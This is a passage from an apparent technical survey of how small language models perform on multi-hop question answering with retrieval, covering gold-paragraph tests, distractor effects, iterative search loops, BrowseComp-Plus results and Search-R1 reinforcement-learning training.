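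The strongest reason to doubt the result is that a similar model scored higher with ordinary search. With supplied passages, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 22.7% overall, which is the 18.5% it answered correctly without them plus a net gain of 4.2 points. Jin and colleagues gave a model of the same family and size the results of one search over all of Wikipedia, and it scored 29.9% on HotpotQA and 34.9% on Natural Questions. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but a model given ideal evidence shouldn't score lower than one given ordinary search results.

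### Evidence gathered by a larger model

Liu and colleagues, who count models under 4 billion parameters as small, took 926 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA that a search agent based on Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. They gave the evidence the agent had retrieved to Qwen3-1.7B. They report that the smaller model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%, and conclude that its main weakness is retrieving information rather than reasoning.

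The two percentages come from different questions. The 47.9% matches the F1 of a 1.7-billion-parameter agent, trained on the larger model's searches, on 500 HotpotQA questions not selected for being answerable. The 926 questions are easier because each was included only if the larger model had found enough evidence and given an answer that agreed with the reference. This selection also removes many of the badly written questions.

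A rough calculation shows how much the selection could matter. The larger agent's F1 on the 500 HotpotQA questions was 60.3. If the small agent had succeeded only on questions that the larger one also got right, it would have scored $47.9/60.3$, or about 79%, on those questions without any help. The same calculation for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the scores were 44.1 and 69.9, gives 63%. These are upper limits, and they treat F1 as if it were the share of questions answered correctly. The small agent's real score on the 926 questions was probably between these limits and 47.9%, so the transferred evidence probably raised its score by less than 27 points.

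The evidence may also have been very easy to read. In Liu and colleagues' system, Qwen3-32B condenses the results of every search into one to three sentences, whichever model is running the search. In one example, the question is which country the director of *The Great Silence* was born in. The larger agent searched twice and received one sentence naming Sergio Corbucci as the director and another giving his birthplace as Italy. If the small model received text like this, it only had to connect two short statements. The larger model had already split the question, written the queries and picked the relevant facts out of the documents.

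So the experiment is better evidence that a 1.7-billion-parameter model can combine facts laid out for it than that it can read raw Wikipedia paragraphs. Even with the facts laid out, it missed about a quarter of the questions. Liu and colleagues examined 66 questions that the larger agent had answered correctly and the trained small agent had missed. The small agent made false claims from memory or discounted the search results in 33 cases and searched too little in 23, with 16 cases showing both problems. In another 13, it misinterpreted the question or answered incorrectly despite having enough information. These counts support their view that search is a large part of the problem, but reading and reasoning errors were common enough to matter.

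### Small models with HotpotQA's gold paragraphs

Pandey's passages often contained too little information, and Liu and colleagues' evidence had probably been simplified in advance. HotpotQA's gold paragraphs are a fairer test, because the question writers worked from them and they are ordinary Wikipedia text. In *Bactrainus*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) ran this test on the development set with two Llama models that they had not trained for the task.

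| Exact match / F1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question only | 21.7 / 29.8 | 31.0 / 41.9 |
| Supporting facts only | 60.1 / 74.5 | 65.6 / 80.0 |
| Both gold paragraphs | 58.3 / 72.4 | 64.7 / 79.2 |
| Gold paragraphs and two similar distractors | 52.5 / 65.5 | 57.3 / 71.0 |
| All supplied paragraphs, usually ten | 45.2 / 57.2 | 46.5 / 58.6 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's exact match rose by almost 37 points when it received the gold paragraphs. These results also put a lower limit on how often it used evidence for questions it couldn't answer alone. Even if it kept every answer it had known, the other correct answers must have come from the remaining 78.3% of the questions:

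$$\frac{58.3-21.7}{100-21.7}\approx 0.47$$

It therefore correctly answered at least 47% of the questions whose answers it didn't already know, about three times the 14.6% that Pandey measured for a model of nearly the same size. The true figure is higher if it got wrong any questions whose answers it had known.

Other small models did worse than Llama but still far better than Pandey's results suggest. Given only the supporting facts, Qwen2 7B, from the generation before Pandey's Qwen models, scored 51.6% exact match. Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 46.8%. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored only 22.2%, but its F1 was 52.0, so it evidently found many answers but worded them differently from the reference. Its exact match score therefore understates how well it read the evidence.

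Models can do even better when one passage is enough. In *OKBench* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B answered 2.8% of open-ended questions correctly without documents and 74.7% with the exact passage that contained the answer. Llama 3.2 3B went from 5.2% to 86.6%. In *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026), Llama 3.2 1B scored 76.0% on Natural Questions, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, with the gold passage among about 4,000 tokens of meaningless filler. Both results are evidence against the idea that models below 7 billion parameters generally can't use a passage.

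Llama 3.1 8B's exact match of 58.3% still leaves many wrong answers that search can't explain, although reading errors don't cause all of them. Barati and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would score 67.5% with only the supporting facts, 7 points more than Llama. Training Llama on HotpotQA raised its score with the supporting facts from 60.1% to 74.0%. Some of this gain probably came from learning how HotpotQA's answers are worded, since training increased exact match more than F1. Flawed questions and incomplete reference answers cause some of the remaining errors.

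The test also doesn't show how well the models combine the two paragraphs. A model given only the gold paragraphs has even fewer wrong answers to choose from than in the distractor setting, so the shortcuts that Min and colleagues described should work better. MuSiQue has fewer of these shortcuts, and *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports much lower scores there for Qwen2.5-7B. Given only the gold documents, the model scored 19.6% exact match on two-hop questions, 15.2% on three-hop and 17.8% on four-hop. The low scores may reflect difficulty combining facts, but if each additional hop made questions harder for the model, it should have done worst on the four-hop questions. The prompt or the strict scoring may have lowered all three scores.

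### When extra passages get in the way

The gold paragraphs were still there when Barati and colleagues added the distractors, but the 8-billion-parameter model's exact match fell by 13 points. By Xia's ratio, the full set of paragraphs provided only 64% of the benefit of the gold paragraphs alone:

$$\frac{45.2-21.7}{58.3-21.7}\approx 0.64$$

The figure for the 70-billion-parameter model is 46%, so distraction isn't limited to small models. The smaller model's F1 fell by 18 points on bridge questions and 14 on comparison questions when it was given all the paragraphs instead of only the supporting facts.

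A few misleading passages can cause most of the drop in scores. Gao and colleagues kept the length of the text fixed and varied how much of it came from related passages that lacked the answer, with filler making up the rest. The scores are for Llama 3.2 1B on HotpotQA.

| Share of distractors that were misleading | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64.5% | 51.0% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 26.0% |
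| 100% | 43.0% | 18.0% |

In the longer text, the first 10% of misleading passages caused 25 of the 33 points lost. Gao and colleagues explain this with the attention mechanism, which decides how much weight each part of the text gets while the model writes its answer. The weight of a passage is proportional to $e^z$, where $z$ measures how well it matches what the model is looking for. In their illustration, the gold passage scores 9, a misleading passage 8 and a filler passage 1. Among 100 filler passages, the gold passage gets

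$$\frac{e^9}{e^9+100e^1}\approx 97\%$$

of the weight. Replacing ten filler passages with misleading ones cuts this to 21%, and replacing the other 90 cuts it to 3%. Real attention is more complicated, but the calculation shows why removing half of the misleading passages may barely help.

The results for short texts matter more for HotpotQA systems, since fifteen 100-word passages come to only about 2,000 tokens. The damage is smaller in short texts and depends on the model. On Natural Questions with 4,000 tokens, replacing filler with misleading passages lowered Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 76.0% to 57.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's only from 89.0% to 82.5%. Gao and colleagues used one gold passage per question, so some of their HotpotQA questions may have lacked half the evidence.

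Telling a model to use the context can make misleading passages more harmful. *RAG-Stress* (2026) gave Mistral-7B misleading passages for HotpotQA questions that it had answered correctly without documents. Under a strict instruction to use the context, the passages misled it on 42% to 51% of these questions, depending on where they appeared in the text. A softer instruction reduced this to between 26% and 32%. Pandey compared similar instructions on a 3-billion-parameter model and found almost no difference. With dense search, the model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 12.5% when allowed to rely on its own knowledge.

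*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) found signs of distraction in search agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. An agent scored higher on three- and four-hop MuSiQue questions when its retrieved text was replaced. The paper attributes the gain to either the length of the original text or the distracting documents in it.

But cutting too much text also hurts performance. Xia tested five models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The models did better with all the supplied passages than with three chunks selected by word matching. A short list can easily leave out one of the two paragraphs needed, and in those tests missing evidence apparently did more harm than distractors.

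### Evidence in stages or all at once

If too much text distracts a model, it might do better receiving the evidence one step at a time than all at once. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues tested this in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), using 1,186 chemistry questions that need one to four hops. Each of eleven models answered the questions without documents, with all the gold passages at once, and in a loop that allowed up to five searches. After each search in the loop, the model wrote a partial answer and used it to plan the next query. Another language model judged the answers.

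Average accuracy was 37.2% without documents, 69.1% with the gold passages and 80.9% with the loop. All eleven models did better with the loop than with the gold passages, by between 2.7 points (Mistral Large) and 25.6 points (GPT-4o). The gold passages were short, about 750 tokens even for a four-hop question, and included no unrelated documents, so too much text probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

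A further test suggests that most of the difference came from the chance to reason in writing. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens per question when given the gold passages, just the answer, compared with 449 in the loop. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the gold passages again and asked them to reason step by step.

| Accuracy | Gold passages | Gold passages with written reasoning | Search loop |
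|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Written reasoning accounts for almost 22 points of GPT-4o's 25.6-point gain, and the loop added another 3 to 4 points for each model. Astaraki and colleagues attribute this further gain to coordinating the searches with the reasoning. The standard Claude model wrote less in the loop than when reasoning over the gold passages, so longer output can't explain its gain from the loop. But the loop retrieved up to ten passages per search, and some may have contained useful facts that the gold passages lacked.

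The researchers then looked for the causes of failure in the loop, using only questions that each model had missed without documents.

| Failure | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | The searches never find one of the required facts | 49.2% accuracy, compared with 77.9% without a gap |
| Distractor latch | The model settles on a similar but wrong chemical and keeps searching for it | 30.9% accuracy, compared with 84.8% otherwise |
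| Early stopping | The model answers before it has enough evidence | 61.5% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for well-timed stops |
| Late stopping | The model keeps searching after it has enough evidence | 73.2% accuracy |
| Composition failure | The retrieved text contains the answer, but the model gives another or a vague one | 87.3% of wrong answers |

The accuracy differences probably overstate the harm these failures do, because hard questions are more likely to produce both the failures and wrong answers. The figure for composition failure has the same weakness as Pandey's test. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a composition failure if the right answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, even if that text didn't connect it to the question. When they looked only at cases where the loop had found every required fact, the rate was 58.6%, which is better evidence that the models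 often failed to put the facts together.

In the loop, models also got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without documents. Mistral Large had the highest rate, at 14.1%. Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model got 41.6% of such questions wrong when given passages. Much of that gap may come from Pandey's strict scoring and unsuitable passages, but larger models may also be better at ignoring unhelpful text.

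There are good reasons to doubt that a loop would beat gold paragraphs on HotpotQA with a small model. The smallest model of known size in the chemistry experiment was Llama 3.3 70B. Astaraki and colleagues avoided HotpotQA because its questions have leaked into training data and many don't require retrieval. Written reasoning, the main source of the gain in chemistry, didn't help in Barati and colleagues' HotpotQA tests. With the supporting facts supplied and no worked examples, asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason first lowered its exact match score from 60.1% to 58.8%. HotpotQA questions also have fewer steps than the longest chemistry questions, and a small model that writes more has more chances to put its answer in the wrong form.

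The types of failure are more likely to carry over than the size of the gain. Almost half of the HotpotQA failures that Chen and colleagues sorted came after the system had found both articles, much like the composition failures in chemistry. A distractor latch could easily happen with people's names. For instance, a system might pick the wrong member of Mother Love Bone and spend its remaining searches on that member's career.

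## Comparisons across model sizes and harder questions

When Barati and colleagues supplied HotpotQA's gold paragraphs, Llama 3.1 70B scored only about 6 points higher than the 8B version. Size could matter more when a model has to find the evidence itself, because it must also write queries and judge when it has enough evidence. Liu and colleagues ran five Qwen3 models in the same search loop without first training them to search.

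| F1, untrained models | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 19.4 | 42.3 | 53.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 69.9 |
| MuSiQue | 8.7 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 4.6 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |

On HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter model scored almost 39 points higher than the smallest one. The 32-billion-parameter model scored only 2.1 points higher than the 8-billion one, a difference that could easily be chance on 500 questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder search benchmark, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised the score from 16 to 21. BrowseComp-Plus is less useful for comparing the smallest models, because the 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion models both failed nearly every question. The 0.6-billion model scored higher of the two, most likely by luck.

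The gap between the two largest models doesn't depend only on how hard the benchmark is. They were half a point apart on MuSiQue, which is harder than HotpotQA, and almost 12 points apart on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions draw on pairs of articles, much like HotpotQA's.

Qwen3-32B condenses the search results for every model in this loop, which probably makes the differences between sizes smaller. A laptop that can run only a small model couldn't use Qwen3-32B for this step.

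### What BrowseComp-Plus asks

BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives an example that asks for a 1990s television series. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for over 30 years. The question contains no person's name to search for, and each clue fits many people. BrowseComp's writers wanted answers that are hard to find but easy to check, and they confirmed that ChatGPT at the time couldn't answer the questions even with web access.

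*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constantly changing live web used in the original benchmark with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model look for web pages that supported each clue, and 14 students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages established every part of the answer. This left 830 questions with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, about three times as many as a HotpotQA question has. To find distractors, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the Google results for them.

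On the harder questions, a single search missed most of the evidence documents. With the whole question as the query, Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 14.5% of them in its top five results and 47.7% in its top 100. BM25 found 1.2% and 4.7%. On HotpotQA, the embedding model's average recall in the top ten was 76.4%.

Memory doesn't help much either. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter agent answered only 4.6% of the questions without searching. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered 28% of HotpotQA questions from memory.

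Models have much less trouble reading the evidence than finding it. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all the evidence documents, it answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, and about a third of its errors occurred because the documents were too long for it to process. When it had to search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it answered 10.4% correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% with the evidence and 35.4% when it had to search. The gap between the two models was therefore 10 points when they were given the evidence and 25 points when they had to search for it. A BrowseComp-Plus score mostly measures searching, while a HotpotQA score also reflects a good deal of memory and guessing.

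### Smaller models know less and search less

Liu and colleagues found that smaller models searched less on HotpotQA, although they store less knowledge and should search more. The 1.7-billion-parameter model searched 1.72 times per question, the 8-billion one 2.84 times and the 32-billion one 3.02 times. All three were prompted to look up whatever they needed. An average of 1.72 means that the smallest model searched fewer than two times on at least 14% of the questions, and probably on far more, because any question with three or more searches raises the average.

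Their example of a question about the birthplace of the director of *The Great Silence* shows how this happens. The 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote that it needed to search for the director but never issued a search. It first named Sergio Leone as the director, then expressed doubt and switched to the correct name, Sergio Corbucci. It then guessed that the name sounded Spanish, although Corbucci was Italian.

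Some of the missing searches were due to formatting errors. Small models often wrote their request as ordinary text instead of putting a query between the two markers the system required, so the system didn't detect it. The counts therefore include both models that tended to guess instead of searching and models that couldn't use the search tool, and these problems need different fixes.

Larger models can also search too little. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per BrowseComp-Plus question, despite instructions in the prompt to use the search tool. They also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have a setting for how much they reason before answering.

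| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Embedding-8B as retriever | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 1.9 | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 13.6 | 29.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 23.9 | 34.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, low effort | 2.2 | 24.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 18.4 | 42.9% |

At low effort, the larger model scored 11.5 points higher than the smaller one. Raising the smaller model's effort added 21 points, which put it well ahead of the larger model at low effort. The effort setting changes the amount of reasoning as well as the number of searches, so the extra searches may not account for the whole gain.

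### Letting a model answer its own queries

If an agent could tell what it already knows, it could save time by searching only for what it doesn't. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activity in its last four layers and estimates how likely the model is to answer a query correctly from memory. The estimates were well calibrated, meaning that the model would correctly answer roughly 80% of the queries given 80% confidence.

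They then ranked the queries from the search loop by confidence. The model had to answer the highest-ranked queries from memory, and it searched for the rest. The table shows how many points each model lost on HotpotQA. Both smaller models had been trained to always search.

| Share of queries answered from memory | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
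| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to copy searches by the 32B model | 1.9 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own searches with the 32B model's guidance | 0.8 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Qwen3-32B, the large model, could skip 10% of its searches with almost no drop in score, while the small models lost 4.8 and 9.0 points from skipping 5%. Part of the reason is that each model skipped searches for a fixed share of queries, ranked by confidence, rather than for every query above a set confidence level. Qwen3-32B had high confidence in over 40% of its queries, so nearly all of its top 5% were safe to skip. The small models had high confidence in few of theirs, so their top 5% could include queries they were unsure about.

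Even so, the 9-point loss is suspiciously large. That model searched 2.84 times per question, so 5% of its queries could affect at most $0.05\times2.84$, or 14.2%, of the questions. If the loss is in F1 points, the average loss on each affected question was at least

$$\frac{9.0}{0.142}\approx 63$$

points, and the model's average F1 on all questions was only 56.2. Nearly every affected answer must have gone from right to wrong. Faulty memory could do that, but it is also possible that the instruction to answer from memory disrupted a model that had learned never to do so. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search. The experiment supports this for the two models they trained, but they didn't report the same test for an untrained small model.

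### Small specialists against larger generalists

Long before these experiments, much smaller models could find both articles for a HotpotQA question because their developers had trained them only for that task. The encoders in Xiong and colleagues' multi-hop dense retrieval, which searches a second time with the first passage attached to the question, have about 125 million parameters. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) compares versions trained on different hardware. The version trained on eight 32-gigabyte graphics cards put both gold paragraphs in the top two for 67.7% of questions. The version trained on a single 12-gigabyte card, which could process far fewer examples at once, did so for 44.0%, still well above the 25.2% for a single-search retriever trained on the eight large cards.

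Xiong and colleagues' system reached an answer F1 of 75.3 in 2020 when combined with a reader that was also trained on HotpotQA. The untrained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored 53.4 and 58.2 in the loop described above. With one search, Jin and colleagues' untrained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models scored more than 30 points below Xiong and colleagues' system in exact match.

These gaps exaggerate the advantage of specialization. The older system searched only HotpotQA's own paragraphs from 2017, while Liu and colleagues searched a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2021, which has more competing passages and in which some answers have changed. The specialists had also trained on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions, from which they could learn how its answers are worded as well as how to search.

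Zhuang and colleagues' EfficientRAG experiment is a fairer comparison because every method used the same corpus and reader. EfficientRAG uses two small networks to choose its search queries. On the benchmark they were trained for, these networks found almost as much of the evidence as the better of two methods that prompted Llama-3-8B, a model more than ten times their combined size.

*Scaling Down* (Staroverov, 2026) describes a multi-hop retriever with 5.38 million parameters, about 1/1,500 as many as an 8-billion-parameter model. It takes up 20.5 megabytes and completes a search in about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. It ranked the right result first 56% of the time, 2.75 times as often as sBERT, an older embedding model that searched only once. These figures come from what Staroverov calls standardized numerical benchmarks, so they can't be compared with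 the HotpotQA scores. A retriever of this size also needs another model to read the results and answer the question.

### A model with two sizes

In *T-Search*, Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained a larger specialist that also leaves the answer to another model. The specialist searches in up to five rounds and returns at most ten passages, with a short reason for each. To keep old search results from piling up, the system clears the specialist's context after each round and carries over only the passages it chose to save and its notes on what is still missing.

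T-Search is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. It has 35 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active for any one token, so its computation per token is comparable to that of a 3-billion-parameter model. It needs much more memory, because all the sub-networks have to be available. At four bits per parameter it would need about 17.5 gigabytes, over four times as much as an 8-billion-parameter model. Tsymboi and colleagues run an eight-bit version on an H200, a data-center graphics card. The inactive parameters can also store facts, so a model like this may store far more facts than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model.

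| Share of BrowseComp-Plus evidence in the final ten passages | Total parameters | Active parameters | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T-Search | 35B | 3B | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model it was built from | 35B | 3B | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 27B | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 53.5% |

Training raised recall by almost 22 points and put T-Search ahead of a model with 11 times as many parameters. All four models ran in the same loop, but only T-Search was trained in it, so the others might do better in a different one. Recall also depended on the search engine. Averaged over seven benchmarks, T-Search's recall ranged from 49.4% with a small embedding model to 62.9% when a language model reordered the results, a difference nearly as large as the 14.4-point average gain from training.

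Neither total nor active parameter count ranks the untrained models reliably. Qwen3.6-27B has fewer total parameters than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but nine times as many active, and it scored 13 points higher. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for two Qwen3 models. Before training, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 41.5% exact match on HotpotQA, while an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, which uses more parameters per token, scored 31.6%.

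### The best results in late 2026

The strongest systems now answer most BrowseComp-Plus questions. In August 2025, the best score Chen and colleagues reported was 70.1%, from GPT-5. By November 2026, Vuong and colleagues had reached 94.9% with GPT-5.4. *AtlasNav* (2026) reports 92.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark itself, since *FineVerify* (2026) confirmed mistakes in its annotations.

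Much of the progress came from better harnesses, the software that runs a model's searches and selects the text the model receives. The one in *CORE* searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens but returns only the most relevant snippet of each. The model can retrieve more of the surrounding text, and the harness doesn't repeat snippets it has already returned. With a 30-billion-parameter agent, accuracy was 62.6% using plain passage search. Reranking the passages and returning snippets raised this to 70.8%, and the tools for managing the context raised it to 80.1%.

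In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 16 agents per question. Some searched without seeing what the rest had found, so that an early wrong answer wouldn't spread, and others checked each candidate answer. With this system, GPT-5 scored 88.3%, compared with 72.9% in earlier published results.

| BrowseComp-Plus | Model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Vuong and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 94.9% |
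| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5 | 88.3% |
| Vuong and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 87.1% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen 3.5-27B | 82.6% |
| Zou and colleagues, after training | Qwen3-4B | 14.0% (exact match) |

Small models are far behind in these results. *CAFE* (2026) reports an exact match of 7.7% for a trained Qwen2.5-7B. Size doesn't explain all of the gap, because exact match is stricter than the judge models that scored the larger systems, and both small models come from older generations. *Bathys* (2026) reports a much better result on the original BrowseComp for a newer model with 9 billion parameters, just above the usual limit for a small one. It scored 66.5% after training, up from 18.3%. GPT-5's published score on that benchmark was 54.9%.

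The high scores on BrowseComp-Plus depend partly on its small collection. Vuong and colleagues also tested 232 BrowseComp-style questions on six million Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.4 answered 51.3% of them, using almost 42 searches per question, and Qwen3.8-27B answered 34.1%. The questions differ from those in BrowseComp-Plus, so the size of the collection may not account for the whole drop in scores.

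On HotpotQA, *WFM* (2026) reports an accuracy of 89.6% when the system may fall back on the model's memory and 84.3% when it must decline questions it lacks evidence for. On MuSiQue, the figures are 69.8% and 52.6%. These accuracy scores can't be compared directly with the F1 scores on the official leaderboard. HotpotQA's ambiguous questions probably leave little room for improvement at this level, but there is still considerable room on MuSiQue.

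### Equal sizes, unequal training

Scores can differ as much between models of the same size as between models of very different sizes. Vuong and colleagues ran two search agents, each with 30 billion parameters and about 3 billion active, in the same harness. One scored 80.1% on BrowseComp-Plus and the other 62.4%. Their developers had trained them on different search tasks, so comparing either one with a smaller model would partly measure the effect of that training.

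The same problem affects comparisons within a series such as Qwen3. Besides size, its models may also differ in their training text, how much training they had with search tools and how they were trained to format answers. If an 8-billion-parameter model beats a 1.7-billion one, that is good evidence about which of the two to use, but it doesn't show how much the small model would gain from more parameters alone.

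When Zou and colleagues gave their two Qwen3 models the same additional training, the gap between them in HotpotQA exact match shrank from 9.9 points to 0.7. Most of the larger model's initial lead on HotpotQA therefore came from something the smaller one could learn. For BrowseComp-Plus, they trained the models on a different set of questions. Both improved, but the gap widened from 2.5 points to 3.5.

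## Training small models to search

Further training changes a model's behavior without changing its size. If brief training fixes a small model's poor searching, the cause was a learned habit, such as answering too early, rather than a limit set by its number of parameters. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the same training nearly closed a 10-point gap between two models on HotpotQA, which supports this kind of inference.

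The inference works in only one direction, because a weakness may remain after training simply because the training was inadequate. A higher score also doesn't show which weakness went away. Part of the gain may come from learning how the benchmark's answers are worded, as it probably did in Barati and colleagues' training experiment. The evidence is stronger if the gains carry over to other benchmarks and remain under lenient scoring. The most useful check is a comparison with a second model that gets the same training but can search only once.

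### How Search-R1 works

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 by reinforcement learning, without showing it examples of good searches. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to a reward more likely.

A short instruction tells the model to reason first, to write a query between two search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two answer tags. When the model closes a query, the program running it pauses generation, sends the query to the retriever and inserts the top three passages into the text, and the model then continues. If the model has written neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a sentence telling it to rethink. The run ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four actions.

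One question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. The trained 7-billion-parameter model searched for the fragrance, found Britney Spears's name, and searched for her birthplace, which is McComb, Mississippi. It then made a third search to confirm the state. A model with similar training but no search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

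The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model gets nothing for using the tags correctly, finding a gold paragraph or searching twice. To turn this one number into a lesson for a whole run, Jin and colleagues mainly used an algorithm called PPO. It trains a second network to predict the reward, then makes the words in a run more likely if the result beat the prediction and less likely if it fell short. They also tested GRPO, which needs no second network. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward $R_i$ with the others:

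$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of five runs on a question are right, the mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each word in the right runs then gets a value of about 1.2, and each word in the wrong runs about −0.8. If all five runs fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with a small model that rarely completes a successful search.

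Part of the text in every run comes from Wikipedia. Training on that text would make the model more or less likely to produce words it didn't generate, so Search-R1 leaves them out when it calculates the training updates. When that text was included, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 32.5% on HotpotQA instead of 43.3%.

The training used about 170,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics cards. In the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly learned to drop filler words, and its reward rose only slightly. Later it learned to search more often, and its reward rose much faster.

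### The gain over one search

The table compares Search-R1 with direct retrieval under the same search conditions. Instruct models are base models with extra training in following instructions. The one-search scores in every row come from instruct models that weren't trained to search.

| Exact match | HotpotQA, one search | HotpotQA, Search-R1 | Gain | Natural Questions, one search | Natural Questions, Search-R1 | Gain |
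|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B base | 25.5% | 28.4% | +2.9 | 34.8% | 40.6% | +5.8 |
| 3B instruct | 25.5% | 32.4% | +6.9 | 34.8% | 34.1% | −0.7 |
| 7B base | 29.9% | 43.3% | +13.4 | 34.9% | 48.0% | +13.1 |
| 7B instruct | 29.9% | 37.0% | +7.1 | 34.9% | 39.3% | +4.4 |
| 14B base | 27.9% | 46.8% | +18.9 | 32.7% | 48.6% | +15.9 |
| 14B instruct | 27.9% | 43.6% | +15.7 | 32.7% | 42.4% | +9.7 |

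The 7-billion-parameter base model gained as much on Natural Questions as on HotpotQA. If training had mainly taught it to find a second article, the gain on HotpotQA should have been much larger. The equal gains suggest it mostly learned skills that help with both kinds of question, such as giving short answers, reading passages more carefully and wording queries better. Over all six rows, the average gain was 10.8 points on HotpotQA and 8.0 on Natural Questions.

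However, the 7-billion-parameter model had been trained on both benchmarks. Among benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, it gained 5.3 points on TriviaQA and 6.5 on PopQA, which are mostly single-hop. It gained far more on the multi-hop ones: 14.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 13.8 on MuSiQue and 22.4 on Bamboogle. Some of its improvement was therefore specific to multi-hop questions, and training on Natural Questions probably inflated its gain on that benchmark.

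Training can help a lot even without a search engine. When Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model to reason and answer from memory, it scored 29.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 13.4% for the instruct model without this training. On HotpotQA the scores were 24.2% and 18.3%. Rewarding right answers probably taught the model to use what it knew and to answer in the expected form, rather than teaching it many new facts. Those skills would also help a model that reads the results of one search.

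The missing control is therefore a one-search model trained in the same way, with the same questions and reward. Jin and colleagues' trained baselines don't retrieve anything. Repeated searching would account for about 3 of the 13.4 points if a trained one-search model reached 40% on HotpotQA, and about 11 if it reached 32%.

A later test points toward the smaller figure. In *FrugalRAG*, Java, Koundinyan and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on HotpotQA, where it averaged only 1.28 searches per question. If it always searched at least once, it made a second search for at most 28% of the questions. With another language model judging the answers, it scored 46.2%, compared with 45.5% for an untrained model with one search. This may have been a different version from the one that gained 13.4 points in exact match. But a gain that large in exact match and only 0.7 points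 under a lenient judge would fit a model that had mostly learned to word its answers as HotpotQA does. Search-R1's lead was larger on the other multi-hop benchmarks, at 7.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 6.8 on MuSiQue.

### A reward for using the tags correctly

The 3-billion-parameter base model seemed limited by its size. After training, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than one search on the three mostly single-hop benchmarks, but hardly any higher on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. These are the scores we would expect from a model that had learned to answer well from one search but not to make a second.

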